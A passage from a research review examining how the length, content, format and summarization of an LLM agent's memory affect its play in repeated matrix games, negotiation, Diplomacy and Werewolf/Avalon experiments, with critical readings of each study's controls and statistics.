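| *Among Us*, Chi and colleagues | Latest observations and own actions | Only what is in the latest observations | Condensed memory, previous plan | Original record of older events |

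## Experiments that change the history shown in repeated games

Published arenas rarely isolate the effect of an agent's memory, because too much else varies with it. Repeated matrix games, in which players choose from a short list of actions and a fixed table gives the payoffs, avoid most of this problem. Eighty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma consist of 160 choices between two options, and those choices and the payoff table determine everything else that happened. Software can print the whole record without error, so researchers can cut, rewrite or even falsify it without changing the rest of the prompt.

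Three effects are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent has played 20 rounds against an opponent that defected in 15 of them.

| Change | Example | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer facts | The harness shows only the last 3 rounds | The other 17 rounds |
| Different format | The harness prints sentences instead of a table | Nothing |
| Different emphasis | The harness adds the line "Opponent cooperation rate: 25%" | Nothing, since the agent could have counted |

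Cutting the record to 3 rounds removes facts, but it also shortens the prompt and makes each remaining round more prominent. If the agent then plays differently, any of these three changes could be the reason.

### Llama2 and the opponent that always defects

Most early experiments with language models in repeated games lasted no more than about ten rounds, too few for the length of the history to matter. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) extended the prisoner's dilemma to 100 rounds and ran each game 100 times. To decide how much history to show, they first played their models against an opponent that always defects. The best reply is to defect every time, so cooperating is a mistake once the pattern is clear.

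The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama2 stopped cooperating within about five to ten rounds. Given only the last 10 rounds, it kept defecting to the end. With the full history, it soon began to cooperate again and did so almost every time after round 50, although the opponent had never cooperated. The number of past rounds shown did not change how Llama3 or GPT-3.5 behaved.

Missing facts can't explain this, because ten defections in a row point to the same reply as a hundred. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama2 generally preferred positive-sounding options and used long prompts poorly. They didn't test the two explanations separately.

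In the same project, an early version of the prompt listed every round but gave no running totals, and Llama2 often failed when the researchers asked how many times a player had cooperated or how many points it had. Once they added the totals, its answers were almost perfect. The totals emphasized information that was already in the prompt, and the model no longer had to do the arithmetic. This test measured only Llama2's answers to questions, not its moves.

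### The memory curse

The largest experiment on history length found the opposite effect on cooperation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play one another for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and ran each combination three times. The agents knew that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another, and the prompt asked them to maximize their long-run payoff and to reason before choosing. There were four games:

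- *Prisoner's dilemma.* Each player gets 200 points if both cooperate and 100 if both defect. A lone defector gets 300 and the other player nothing.
- *Public goods game.* Three players each keep one point or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally. A contributor gets back only half of its own point, but everyone does best if all contribute.
- *Traveler's dilemma.* Two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gets a bonus of 2 and the higher claimant pays a penalty of 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
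- *Trust game.* Each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. One of them can take 20 by defecting against a cooperating partner, who then gets nothing.

The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices with a 2-round window and then with an 80-round window, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
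| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

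Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed" and 10 as "immune". Cooperation fell in all 18 cursed combinations, by amounts ranging from 3 points for Mistral-7B in the trust game to 85 for GPT-OSS-120B in the same game. The fall also reduced the players' payoffs. For example, Gemma-3-12B's average payoff in the trust game dropped from 8.59 to 5.19 per round.

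Some history was still better than none. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 3% of trust game rounds with no history, 83% when it saw one round and 99% when it saw three. That makes sense, since tit-for-tat needs only the last move. With longer windows, cooperation fell to 58% at 10 rounds and 15% at 20.

With three runs per combination, some of the averages are very uncertain. In the traveler's dilemma with a 40-round window, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time, with a standard deviation of 47 points. A spread like this arises when the model cooperates almost throughout one run and hardly at all in the other two. Even a small standard deviation can mislead. In the public goods game with an 80-round window, GPT-OSS-20B contributed in 5.2% of rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.4, but a separate table for what looks like the same setup lists 21.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.3.

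The word "immune" is also too strong. Half of the immune cases are in the prisoner's dilemma, where five models cooperated in practically every round once they had any history. Their records therefore contained almost nothing but cooperation, whatever their length, so these games don't show how the models would have reacted to 80 rounds of conflict.

In this design, the agents create the history they later see, so a longer window contains both more text and, after a bad start, more defections. To separate the effects of text length and defections, the researchers had to control the history.

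### The same length with a different record

In the control experiment, the agents in the trust game always saw 80 rounds, most of them invented. The harness printed $80 - X$ invented rounds in which both players cooperated and earned 10 points each, followed by the last $X$ real rounds. The length and layout of the history stayed the same, and only the events in it changed.

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real ones |
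|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

Cooperation rose in all five models when the history included invented rounds, and by a large amount in three. A long prompt alone is therefore not enough to make these models defect. The benefit shrank as real rounds replaced invented ones. Llama-4-Scout cooperated 71% of the time with 10 real rounds, 46% with 20 and 12% with 40.

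All five models cooperated more when shown two real rounds and 78 invented ones than when shown the two real rounds alone (the first and last columns), a difference that Liu and colleagues don't discuss. The invented rounds therefore supplied a lot of good evidence as well as removing bad evidence. The control shows that content can outweigh length, but it doesn't rule out a separate effect of length. To test for that, the researchers would have needed to pad a short record with neutral text.

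A second version of the control, run in the traveler's dilemma, mixed invented defections with the invented cooperation in proportions based on the agents' actual play. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after a purely cooperative invented record and 3% after the mixed one. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 52% to 29%. Gemma-3-12B's barely changed, and the two Llama models cooperated almost every time in both versions.

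The researchers also gave players in the same game windows of different lengths. This comparison is useful because the players have been through the same rounds but can see different numbers of them. In the public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent that saw 2 rounds contributed 38% of the time, while its two partners, which saw 80, contributed 5%. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 71% and 49%. The gap was only 5 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B and close to zero for the Llama models. In the trust game, the agent with the longer window cooperated less in all five models, by 10 to 28 points. But player 1 had the short window and the two players have different payoffs, so some of the gap could come from the role.

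### Whether reasoning makes it worse

Liu and colleagues argue that long records lead the models to reason more about past defections and less about the future benefits of cooperation. Their word counts fit this. With 80 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-20B used 57% fewer words such as "trust" and "mutual" than with 2 rounds, and slightly fewer words such as "betray" and "risk". But an agent that has decided to defect has less reason to write about trust, so the decision could have caused the change in vocabulary.

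A better test is to remove the reasoning. With an 80-round window, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when the prompt asked for only the action, compared with 7% of rounds when it reasoned first. That is the most extreme case, and the paper's summary of the test lists, for each model, only the game in which reasoning hurt most. The full results are mixed. Gemma-3-12B contributed in 53% of public goods rounds with reasoning and in none without it. Even without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game fell from 91% to 2% as the window grew from 2 rounds to 80.

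The 3-round column of the no-reasoning results also looks wrong. Gemma-3-12B never contributed to the public pool with a 2-round window, contributed 79% of the time with 3 rounds, and never contributed with 5. Several other models' results jump similarly at 3 rounds, to values close to their results with reasoning. The 3-round runs may have used the wrong prompt.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With an 80-round window, the trained model cooperated in nearly every round of that game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and 96% of the time in the traveler's dilemma. They had selected the examples by their reasoning, not their final action, but 98% of forward-looking reasoning ended in cooperation. The training may therefore simply have taught the model to cooperate whatever its memory contained.

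### Cutting the history in the middle of a game

Changing the window for a whole game also changes how the agents play early on. A researcher can avoid this by giving every agent the same memory at first and altering it later. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. Each agent played 20 rounds against an opponent that always defected. After 14 rounds, the harness left the history alone, deleted the opponent's defections, or kept only the last 3 or 7 rounds.

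| Change after 14 rounds | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.4 |
| Opponent's defections deleted | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.1 |
| Last 3 rounds kept | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.4 |
| Last 7 rounds kept | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.0 |

Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the evidence of defection deepened the collapse of cooperation, but their control does not support this. Cooperation fell by 5.4 points even when the history was left intact, so most or all of the decline in the other groups would probably have happened anyway. The change in cooperation in those groups differed from the control's by at most 1.7 points. Each group made 672 choices before the cut and 288 after it, so even if all the choices were independent, the standard error of a difference between two groups' changes would be about 4 points. Cooperation also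 fell most under the milder cut, which kept 7 rounds of history rather than 3.

The experiment had little chance of finding an effect. Constant defection calls for the same reply whether an agent sees three rounds of it or 14, so the shorter windows removed nothing the agents needed. The agents had no memory in half of the design, and the published averages include those runs, which would dilute any effect.

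The paper also reports that agents retaliated 92% of the time before the cut and 93% after it, and treats this as evidence of a settled habit that persists without the memory. But the opponent never cooperated, so every move followed a defection by the opponent. The counts show that the 92% is how often an agent that had just defected did so again. Defecting was also the right move throughout, and an agent could work this out from the payoff table without remembering anything.

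### Format and emphasis

The experiments described so far changed which events the agent saw. Two others kept most or all of the events but changed how the harness presented them.

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes through a road network for 40 rounds. Congested roads cost each agent more as more agents use them. The first network has two equally good routes. In equilibrium, where no agent could do better by switching alone, nine agents take each route and each agent pays 300. The second network adds a bridge. Crossing it is never worse for an individual agent than the alternatives, so in equilibrium all 18 cross, but each then pays 360. This is an example of Braess's paradox, in which a new road can leave every driver worse off.

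The researchers compared two ways of showing agents the earlier rounds. In the full-chat version, each agent saw its conversation with the harness, including all its earlier answers and reasoning. In the summarized version, it saw a list of results by round, which the harness generated without using a model. This summary covered every round but left out the agent's earlier text and the conversation layout.

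The history also varied in two other ways. It showed either the agent's payoff or its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route. It also showed either only the agent's own choices or those choices and the number of agents on every route. The table gives the average number of agents on the bridge, where the equilibrium is 18 and human players in an earlier experiment averaged 14.8.

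| What the history showed | Full chat | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff, everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoff, own route only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own route only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

All three kinds of change appear here. Replacing the full chat with a summary mainly changes the format, although it also removes the agent's earlier reasoning. Going from the first row to the second removes facts about the other agents, and play came closer to equilibrium without them. Going from the first row to the third changes the emphasis, because an agent that knows how many others took each route can already calculate its own regret. With summaries, that change alone raised the number of agents on the bridge from 10.9 to 17.4. In the own-route rows, regret is new information, because an agent on this network can't calculate it from its own payoff.

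The uncertainty is hard to judge. The paper gives standard errors of about 2.5 for both figures in the first row, so even a gap of 6.2 would not be statistically significant. But it also gives errors of about 7 for the two-route network, where the averages with full chat are all close to 9, so the reported errors may instead describe variation between rounds. In any case, summaries brought more agents to the bridge in all four rows.

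Agents with the full chat played badly in the two-route network, even though they averaged close to the equilibrium of nine agents per route. The average was close only because the crowd kept moving back and forth. In a typical round, the emptier route had about 15% of the agents when they had the full chat and 40% when they had summaries. Goodyear and colleagues read the agents' reasoning informally and found that those with the full chat often reacted only to the latest round. If most agents saw that one route had been empty, they all moved there together.

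However, equilibrium play doesn't always produce a good result. On the network with the bridge, agents with summaries generally earned less than those with the full chat, because more of them crossed the bridge.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, isolated the effects of format and emphasis more strictly. Two copies of the same model played a 10-round prisoner's dilemma. The harness printed the full history as either a table or sentences, with or without summary statistics, including each player's cooperation rate and total payoff. Each of the four versions had 30 runs.

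The differences in cooperation were mostly small. For GPT-5.2, switching from a plain table to plain sentences lowered cooperation by 6.2 percentage points (p < 0.001). Adding statistics to the sentences raised it by 1.8 points, while adding them to the table lowered it by 1.3. The largest difference between any two versions was 2.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2, neither statistically significant. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 13.8 points, but this was not significant either, so the runs varied too much to show whether the format mattered.

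The same models were far more sensitive to the prompt's short description of each agent's character, which told the agent to maximize its long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. When Ye and colleagues changed this description from two sentences to a bulleted list with nearly the same wording, GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0%. Anyone comparing memories across two studies therefore has to check that the rest of the prompts match.

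The small effects also depend on the opponent. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the last move, adding statistics to the sentences changed its cooperation by an average of 11.4 points, up or down. The change was 2.3 points when it played a copy of itself.

### Where the results agree and where they clash

In each of the three studies that report several models separately, a change of memory affected some models and had almost no effect on others. The same model could also react strongly in one game and not at all in another. For example, a result for GPT-OSS-120B in the trust game doesn't predict what it will do in the prisoner's dilemma. None of these experiments found that a very long record reliably improves play once the agent can see a few rounds.

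Agents did worse with longer histories in both studies, although their cooperation rates moved in opposite directions. Llama2 cooperated more when given a longer record, which lost it points against an opponent that always defects. Most of the models in the memory curse experiment cooperated less, and a pair that stopped cooperating also lost points. Cooperation rates alone would not have shown that performance fell in both cases.

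The two problems seem to have different causes. In the memory curse experiment, replacing the content of the record restored much of the cooperation, which suggests that the defections in the record had reduced it. Llama2's opponent defected in every round, so a longer window only added more defections. The length of the history seems the more likely cause in that case, though nobody ran the control needed to confirm this.

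Inserting invented cooperative rounds had a large effect in the trust game, but Monoli and colleagues saw no clear change when they deleted real defections. A record of 78 cooperative rounds, even invented ones, gives an agent a strong reason to trust its opponent, while a record that shows nothing of the opponent gives it no reason to. The partner in the trust game could also respond to renewed cooperation, unlike a program that always defects.

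The format of the history had a large effect on GPT-4o in the routing game and a small effect on newer models in the prisoner's dilemma. The newer models may be better at reading the history, or their history may have been easier to read. The prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds, which are easy to read in any format. The routing game lasted four times as long, and its full-chat version filled the prompt with the agent's old reasoning. Because the two studies used different models and different games, they can't show which difference explains the gap.

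### Why these games say little about lost promises

In all five studies, software edited the history by cutting old rounds, deleting defections, inserting false ones or rearranging the list. No agent played from a summary written by a model. The experiments can therefore show what happens when rounds are missing or invented, but not how often a model drops a condition, attributes a promise to the wrong player or leaves out a date when it writes a summary.

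The players also never exchanged messages, so an agent could stop cooperating but couldn't break an agreement about a particular round.

Losing history also does less harm in matrix games because the rounds resemble one another. An agent that can't see round 12 can often guess what happened from rounds 13 and 14. An agent can't recover a lost promise, such as France's over Burgundy, from later orders in this way.

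Applying the memory curse to negotiation is risky. Gemma-3-12B cooperated five times as often in the trust game when it saw 2 rounds of history instead of 80, so a designer might give a Diplomacy agent a short window to keep old conflicts from making it less cooperative. That window would also remove any older promises the agent still had to keep.

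## Experiments that change the memory in negotiation and hidden-role games

In negotiation and hidden-role games, much of what an agent has to remember exists only in conversation, and a model often writes the memory. Experiments with these games are therefore closer to the case of France and its one-line summary than matrix-game experiments are, but they are harder to interpret. To find out what a model's summary leaves out, researchers have to compare it with the conversation, and most haven't done so. Only one of the seven studies below counts which facts reach the memory, and it does so for copied statements, not summaries. The others mostly change the memory and compare the results.

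### Summaries of earlier negotiations

In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) had pairs of agents play the same two characters through 40 short scenes, such as two friends choosing a film or one character asking the other to donate to charity. Each agent had a private goal, and GPT-4 scored how far it achieved that goal and how believably it behaved, each from 0 to 10. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3.1.

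When the agents could read the full transcripts of all earlier scenes, all three models did worse as the scenes accumulated. They confused their own character with the partner's, or pursued a goal from an earlier scene. The researchers then replaced each transcript with a summary of 200 to 300 words. With the summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 scored close to the maximum throughout, and Llama-3.1 declined much less than before.

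This doesn't show that the summaries kept the important facts, because an agent could do well in most of the scenes without knowing the past. The summaries may have helped just by removing distracting text.

Goel and Zhu saw this problem and wrote five more scenes that depend on earlier ones. In one of them, a character at a trivia night wants an answer from a friend on the opposing team. The friend had asked for help in an earlier scene, and a human player got the answer by reminding the friend of this. The models did less well. GPT-4o's goal score was 6.9 with summaries and 5.9 with no memory at all, and the other models scored between 6.6 and 6.8 with summaries. Human players did as well as in the easier scenes.

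Goel and Zhu report no scores for agents that played these five scenes with the full transcripts, so nobody can tell whether the summaries left out the useful facts or the agents failed to use facts that the summaries included.

Two further tests with GPT-4o varied the summaries. Scores were highest with 300-word summaries, lower with 50-word ones, and lowest with 1,000-word ones. Goel and Zhu suggest that the short summaries missed details and the long ones added irrelevant material. The total length may also matter, because each scene has its own summary. By the end of 40 scenes, the agent could be reading 40,000 words with 1,000-word summaries, compared with 12,000 with 300-word summaries and 2,000 with 50-word ones.

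The other test removed one of the summary's three parts at a time: the overview of the scene, the negotiation techniques the characters used, or the new facts about the partner. Each removal lowered performance. The paper plots the results of both tests but doesn't print the scores, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are.

None of the three parts is a list of commitments. In one scene, an agent proposed watching its own choice of film that night and the human player's choice the next day. A summary that followed the instructions could record this as a bargaining technique and leave out that the agent had agreed to watch the human player's choice. The human player learned the technique and used it 30 scenes later. Goel and Zhu didn't test whether agents remembered such commitments.

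### Adding a memory to a Diplomacy agent

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a Diplomacy agent that stored each turn's position, messages and orders, and its own sub-goal. To set a new sub-goal, the agent looked up similar past turns and revised its plan based on how they had turned out.

The agent also kept a numerical credibility score for each player. After each turn, it compared what the player had said with what the player then did, marked the statements as truthful or untruthful, and updated the score. The agent could use the score to identify a habitual liar, but the score didn't include the terms of any promise. Breaking a minor promise and seizing a supply center could both count as one untruthful turn.

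The researchers added the agent's parts one at a time to measure what each contributed. Their agent, running on GPT-4, controlled three powers, and Meta's Cicero controlled the other four.

| Part added | Wins | Defeats |
|---|---|---|
| None (language model only) | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Model of the other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| Sub-goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| Negotiation procedure | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| Reflection with memory | 5.2% | 48.7% |
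| Experience from practice games | 6.7% | 44.4% |

Adding reflection with memory lowered the defeat rate by 8.6 percentage points, and adding sub-goals lowered it by 22.2. Guan and colleagues added the parts in a fixed order, so the effect of each one depends on those already in place. The memory step also gave the model an extra chance to criticize its own plan, which might have helped even if the memory had been empty.

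The last row is a better test of the memory's contents, because the researchers added turns from games the agent had played against copies of itself without changing the procedure. These turns can show France how to deal with a strong Germany, but since they come from other games, they don't include what Germany promised earlier in the current one. The comparison also covers only how the games ended. In a separate test, the GPT-4 agents correctly identified their relationships with other players 86% of the time and the others' intentions 75% of the time, but the researchers didn't repeat this test without the memory. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old.

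### Group decisions from compressed notes

The most direct evidence about which facts a memory drops comes from a task without opponents. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave four agents different facts about three options, only one of which was correct. Because the researchers had written the facts, they could check which ones stayed in memory.

In one task, a hospital has to choose a scanner supplier by price, electrical safety and speed of repairs. The correct answer is Ostrava Clinical. Five facts favor it over its main rival, Hallum Diagnostics. For instance, Ostrava bid about 8% less than the others, and Hallum once took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Three other facts, such as Hallum's perfect record in electrical inspections, are decoys that are true and relevant but favor Hallum. The last four are irrelevant, including a magazine's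 criticism of Ostrava's logo.

Each run had four steps:

1. The researchers gave each type of fact (supporting, decoy or irrelevant) either to all four agents or to one agent per fact. This produced eight versions of each of the 60 tasks.
2. In a scripted discussion, the agents stated every fact they held.
3. A memory method compressed the discussion to a token budget, usually 60% of the length of a full list of facts and speakers.
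4. A separate call to the same model chose an option. It saw only the task, the options and the memory.

The summary method instructed the model to keep every distinct piece of evidence, with its conditions and any disagreement. Each of the other methods copied whole statements until the budget ran out, starting with the earliest statements, those made by the fewest agents, those the model judged relevant, or a random selection. The table shows how often the final choice was correct, averaged over all versions of the tasks.

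| Memory | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 42.2% | 30.6% |
| Summary | 72.0% | 58.7% |
| First mentioned | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| Random | 64.5% | 63.4% |
| Rarest first | 64.0% | 63.0% |
| Relevant first | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| All facts, no budget | 73.1% | 72.6% |

Qwen did almost as well with its own summaries as with all the facts, while Llama did 14 points worse. Raising the summary budget to 80% brought Llama's score only to 60.6%, so lack of space was probably not the main problem. Imel and colleagues didn't check which facts the summaries contained, so it's unclear whether Llama omitted facts, altered them, or kept them in a form it then misread. They also didn't test summaries with the two newer DeepSeek models in the study.

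### Which facts disappeared

The researchers knew exactly what the copied statements left out. They ran the same methods on HiddenBench, an older set of 65 tasks in which the facts every agent knows point to a wrong answer and the facts only one agent knows point to the right one. With Qwen, the first-mentioned method kept 86% of the shared facts and 26% of the private ones, and the model chose correctly 22% of the time. The rarest-first method kept 12% of the shared facts and 98% of the private ones, and accuracy rose to 88%. With summaries, accuracy was 51%.

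The rarest-first method, which keeps whatever the fewest players said, is a poor general rule for memory because it does poorly on some of the researchers' tasks. When all the agents knew the supporting facts and only one knew each decoy, it led to a correct choice only 18% to 40% of the time, depending on the model and on who held the irrelevant facts.

Choosing relevant facts had a different weakness, because the decoys are relevant too. When the supporting facts were private and the decoys shared, Qwen's relevant-first memories kept an average of 4.4 of the five supporting facts, but also 1.9 of the three decoys. When the irrelevant facts were private as well, Qwen chose correctly 74% of the time with relevant-first memories and 97% of the time with rarest-first memories, which contained almost no decoys.

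Accuracy depended most on the balance of evidence left in the memory, measured as the number of supporting facts minus the number of decoys. The full set of 12 facts has 5 supporting facts and 3 decoys, a balance of +2. At a balance of −2, Qwen was right 13.5% of the time and Llama 10.3%. Both were right about 76% of the time at +2 and about 96% at +4 or more.

For example, one agent mentions Hallum's nine-day delay in the discussion. The first-mentioned method may leave this fact out because it has already used much of its budget on facts that everyone knew, but it keeps the statement that Hallum's engineers answered 90% of repair calls within two hours. Every line in the resulting memory is true, but the lines about Hallum's repairs are all favorable, so the model that has to decide chooses Hallum. When the supporting facts were private and the decoys were shared, Qwen picked the decoy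 option in 71% of decisions with the first-mentioned method, and Llama did so in 63%.

With summaries, Qwen also scored lower when the decoys were the shared facts (47% to 56%) than when the supporting facts were shared and the decoys were private (86% to 91%). The summaries probably didn't cause this gap, because almost the same gap appeared when the model could see all the facts.

### Too much weight on repeated claims

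Much of that gap came from the tag at the start of each copied statement, which listed the agents who had made it. The models gave more weight to statements with several names. When Imel and colleagues showed the models all the facts without the tags, accuracy with shared decoys rose by 14 points for Qwen, by 13 points for Llama, and from 73% to 97% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Assigning the speaker tags to the facts at random also raised accuracy, by 13 points for both Qwen and Llama, so the agents decided better with wrong tags than with correct ones. Wrong tags could help because the researchers had handed out the facts, which made a statement from four agents no more reliable than a statement from one. In a hidden-role game, where it matters who accused whom, wrong tags would do harm. Even in the tasks the researchers used, removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points when the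 shared facts were the useful ones.

### Facts that nobody mentioned

The scripted agents stated everything they knew. When the agents instead discussed the HiddenBench tasks freely, they were less accurate with the full transcript than with an empty memory. Qwen's accuracy was 22% with the transcript and 34% with an empty memory, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's was 26% and 36%. The difference was smaller for Llama.

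A text search found that the agents had stated at most 2.4% of the private facts in full. The search would miss paraphrases, and the agents were prompted to reply in only one or two sentences. Still, when the models received all the facts directly, they chose correctly 62% to 90% of the time, so a lot of the evidence apparently never entered the discussion.

Asking the agents to state their evidence before recommending anything raised Llama's accuracy with the full transcript by 31 points, but had no clear effect on Qwen. The memory method then made a difference for Llama again, which scored 57% with rarest-first memories, 53% with summaries and 23% with first-mentioned memories. Before the change, these three scores had been within about three points of each other.

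Before blaming a summary for a missing fact, a researcher therefore has to check that someone mentioned it. Players in a game also have reasons to withhold facts. If the French player never tells Germany about the English fleet, Germany's notes are unlikely to include it.

### Werewolf speeches rewritten as evidence

A summary can also help by leaving out how something was said. Werewolf players try to influence one another's votes, and a model may treat a forceful speech as an instruction. Song, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Survival* (2025) with WereBench, a dataset based on a televised Werewolf show with human players.

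The models received the public record of a game up to a certain point and answered two kinds of questions. Speech questions had nine possible answers and tested, for example, whether the models could spot a lie or choose a persuasive argument. For decision questions, the models named a player to vote out and identified the members of the opposing side. The researchers compared their votes with those of the winning side's best player, and their guesses with the true roles.

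One version replaced the speeches with a neutral summary that kept each claim, its speaker and the public votes, but left out commands and similar phrasing. In an invented example, "Trust me, I'm the seer, so everyone must vote out player 7" would become "Player 4 claims to be the seer and accuses player 7." People checked the summaries for accuracy and neutrality.

| Model | Decisions, original | Decisions, rewritten | Speech, original | Speech, rewritten |
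|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 43.0% | 43.2% | 31.7% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.4% | 57.3% | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 49.6% | 52.9% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5 | 61.7% | 62.5% | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 68.1% | 68.8% | 60.2% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.8% | 56.7% | 61.4% | 58.0% |

The original decision scores in this table are averages of the two decision scores in the paper's main results. Compared with these averages, all six models made slightly better decisions with the rewritten speeches. Song and colleagues report a 4.1% fall for GPT-5-nano, which doesn't match their main results. The two largest gains, for Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1, were only about as big as the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

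The speech scores fell for three models, possibly because a player's exact words matter more for spotting a lie than for counting who has accused whom. A summary that helps an agent vote might therefore make the agent worse at judging whether someone is sincere.

These summaries also had advantages that an agent's own notes usually lack, because someone had checked them and no model had to rewrite them every round. The experiment shows what a faithful summary might do, but it did not measure how often agents write one.

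A neutral account of the speeches can't replace an agent's private knowledge either. Song and colleagues mention a game between language models in which the witch, who can save a player from the werewolves, had rescued a villager. A werewolf then claimed to have been the victim of that attack. The witch believed the claim, which it could recognize as false only by remembering whom it had saved.

### Reputations in repeated games of Avalon

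In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) studied memory across games. Five GPT-5.1 agents played 50 games of Avalon in a row, with new random roles each time. During each game, they could see its discussions, votes and mission results. After each game, the harness revealed everyone's role, and each agent wrote a short assessment of its own play and a brief observation about every other player.

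In the next game, an agent received its last three self-assessments and all its observations about the others. It no longer had the earlier transcripts to check them against.

The agents soon treated these observations as reputations. In game 3, Bob recommended Alice and Diana for a team because both tended to "play pretty straightforwardly early", a judgment based on only two games. A keyword search found 105 such references to past games in the discussions.

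The reputations seem to have affected who got onto teams. By game 20, Alice and Diana had received the most positive descriptions, and Bob and Eve the fewest. Over the remaining games, Alice and Diana had 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than Bob and Eve, who had 103. The difference was still 38% when Ellawela left out cases in which a leader had chosen itself.

Ellawela didn't test whether the reputations were accurate, and there is good reason to doubt that they were. All five players were the same model. Since the harness assigned roles at random, Alice was no more likely than Eve to get a good role in the next game. Her better reputation may partly reflect luck, if she drew good roles more often in the first 20 games.

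The agents described the same player differently depending on his role. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. They may have noticed a real difference in how he played, which would help them in later games. But they already knew his role when they wrote the description, so they may have called him straightforward because he had turned out to be good. The counts would be much better evidence of a real difference if the agents had written their observations before the harness revealed the roles.

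Some agents noticed the danger of relying on past games. In game 35, Bob warned that doing so "can be a trap if either of you rolled evil this time."

Another 120 games, with five to ten players each, compared agents with and without this memory. Evil won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without, so memory may have helped the good side, though a difference of this size could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that the reputations were accurate, because the agents also had their self-assessments and could have learned to play better from those.

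### Dead players and a poisoned suspect

Some of the earliest hidden-role agents made cruder errors. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a Werewolf agent on GPT-3.5 whose memory consisted of the 15 most recent messages, a selection of important older ones, and a reflection on the situation.

A fixed rule selected the older messages by points. Messages that gave the agent its role got 5 points, those about a player's elimination 4, those about a revealed or suspected role 3, those about the use of the witch's potions 2, and all others 1.

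When the researchers removed these older messages, the agent could treat a dead player as alive or forget a role that someone had revealed. They report these errors only for this reduced version of the agent. The errors probably occur because, once the announcement of a death is no longer among the last 15 messages, the agent has no record of it unless the reflection mentions it.

Xu and colleagues also asked a person to judge 50 responses from each version of the agent. The complete version gave the highest share of reasonable responses. But unreasonable responses included those with forgotten roles, invented facts or odd strategies, so this score doesn't measure memory loss alone.

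The paper prints most of the texts that led to one decision, so readers can trace a suspicion from one text to the next. The agent is player 2, the witch, and can use its bottle of poison once.

- *Speech.* The suspicion concerns how player 1 behaved in the discussion. The paper doesn't include player 1's words, so a reader can't check whether the suspicion was fair.
- *Answers.* To prepare its reflection, the agent answers seven questions. It writes that player 1 might be a werewolf who is steering the conversation away from roles. In another answer, it says that it doesn't know enough and will hold off on using the poison.
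- *Reflection.* The suspicion appears again in almost the same words. The decision to save the poison is missing, although the agent still plans to gather information before drawing conclusions.
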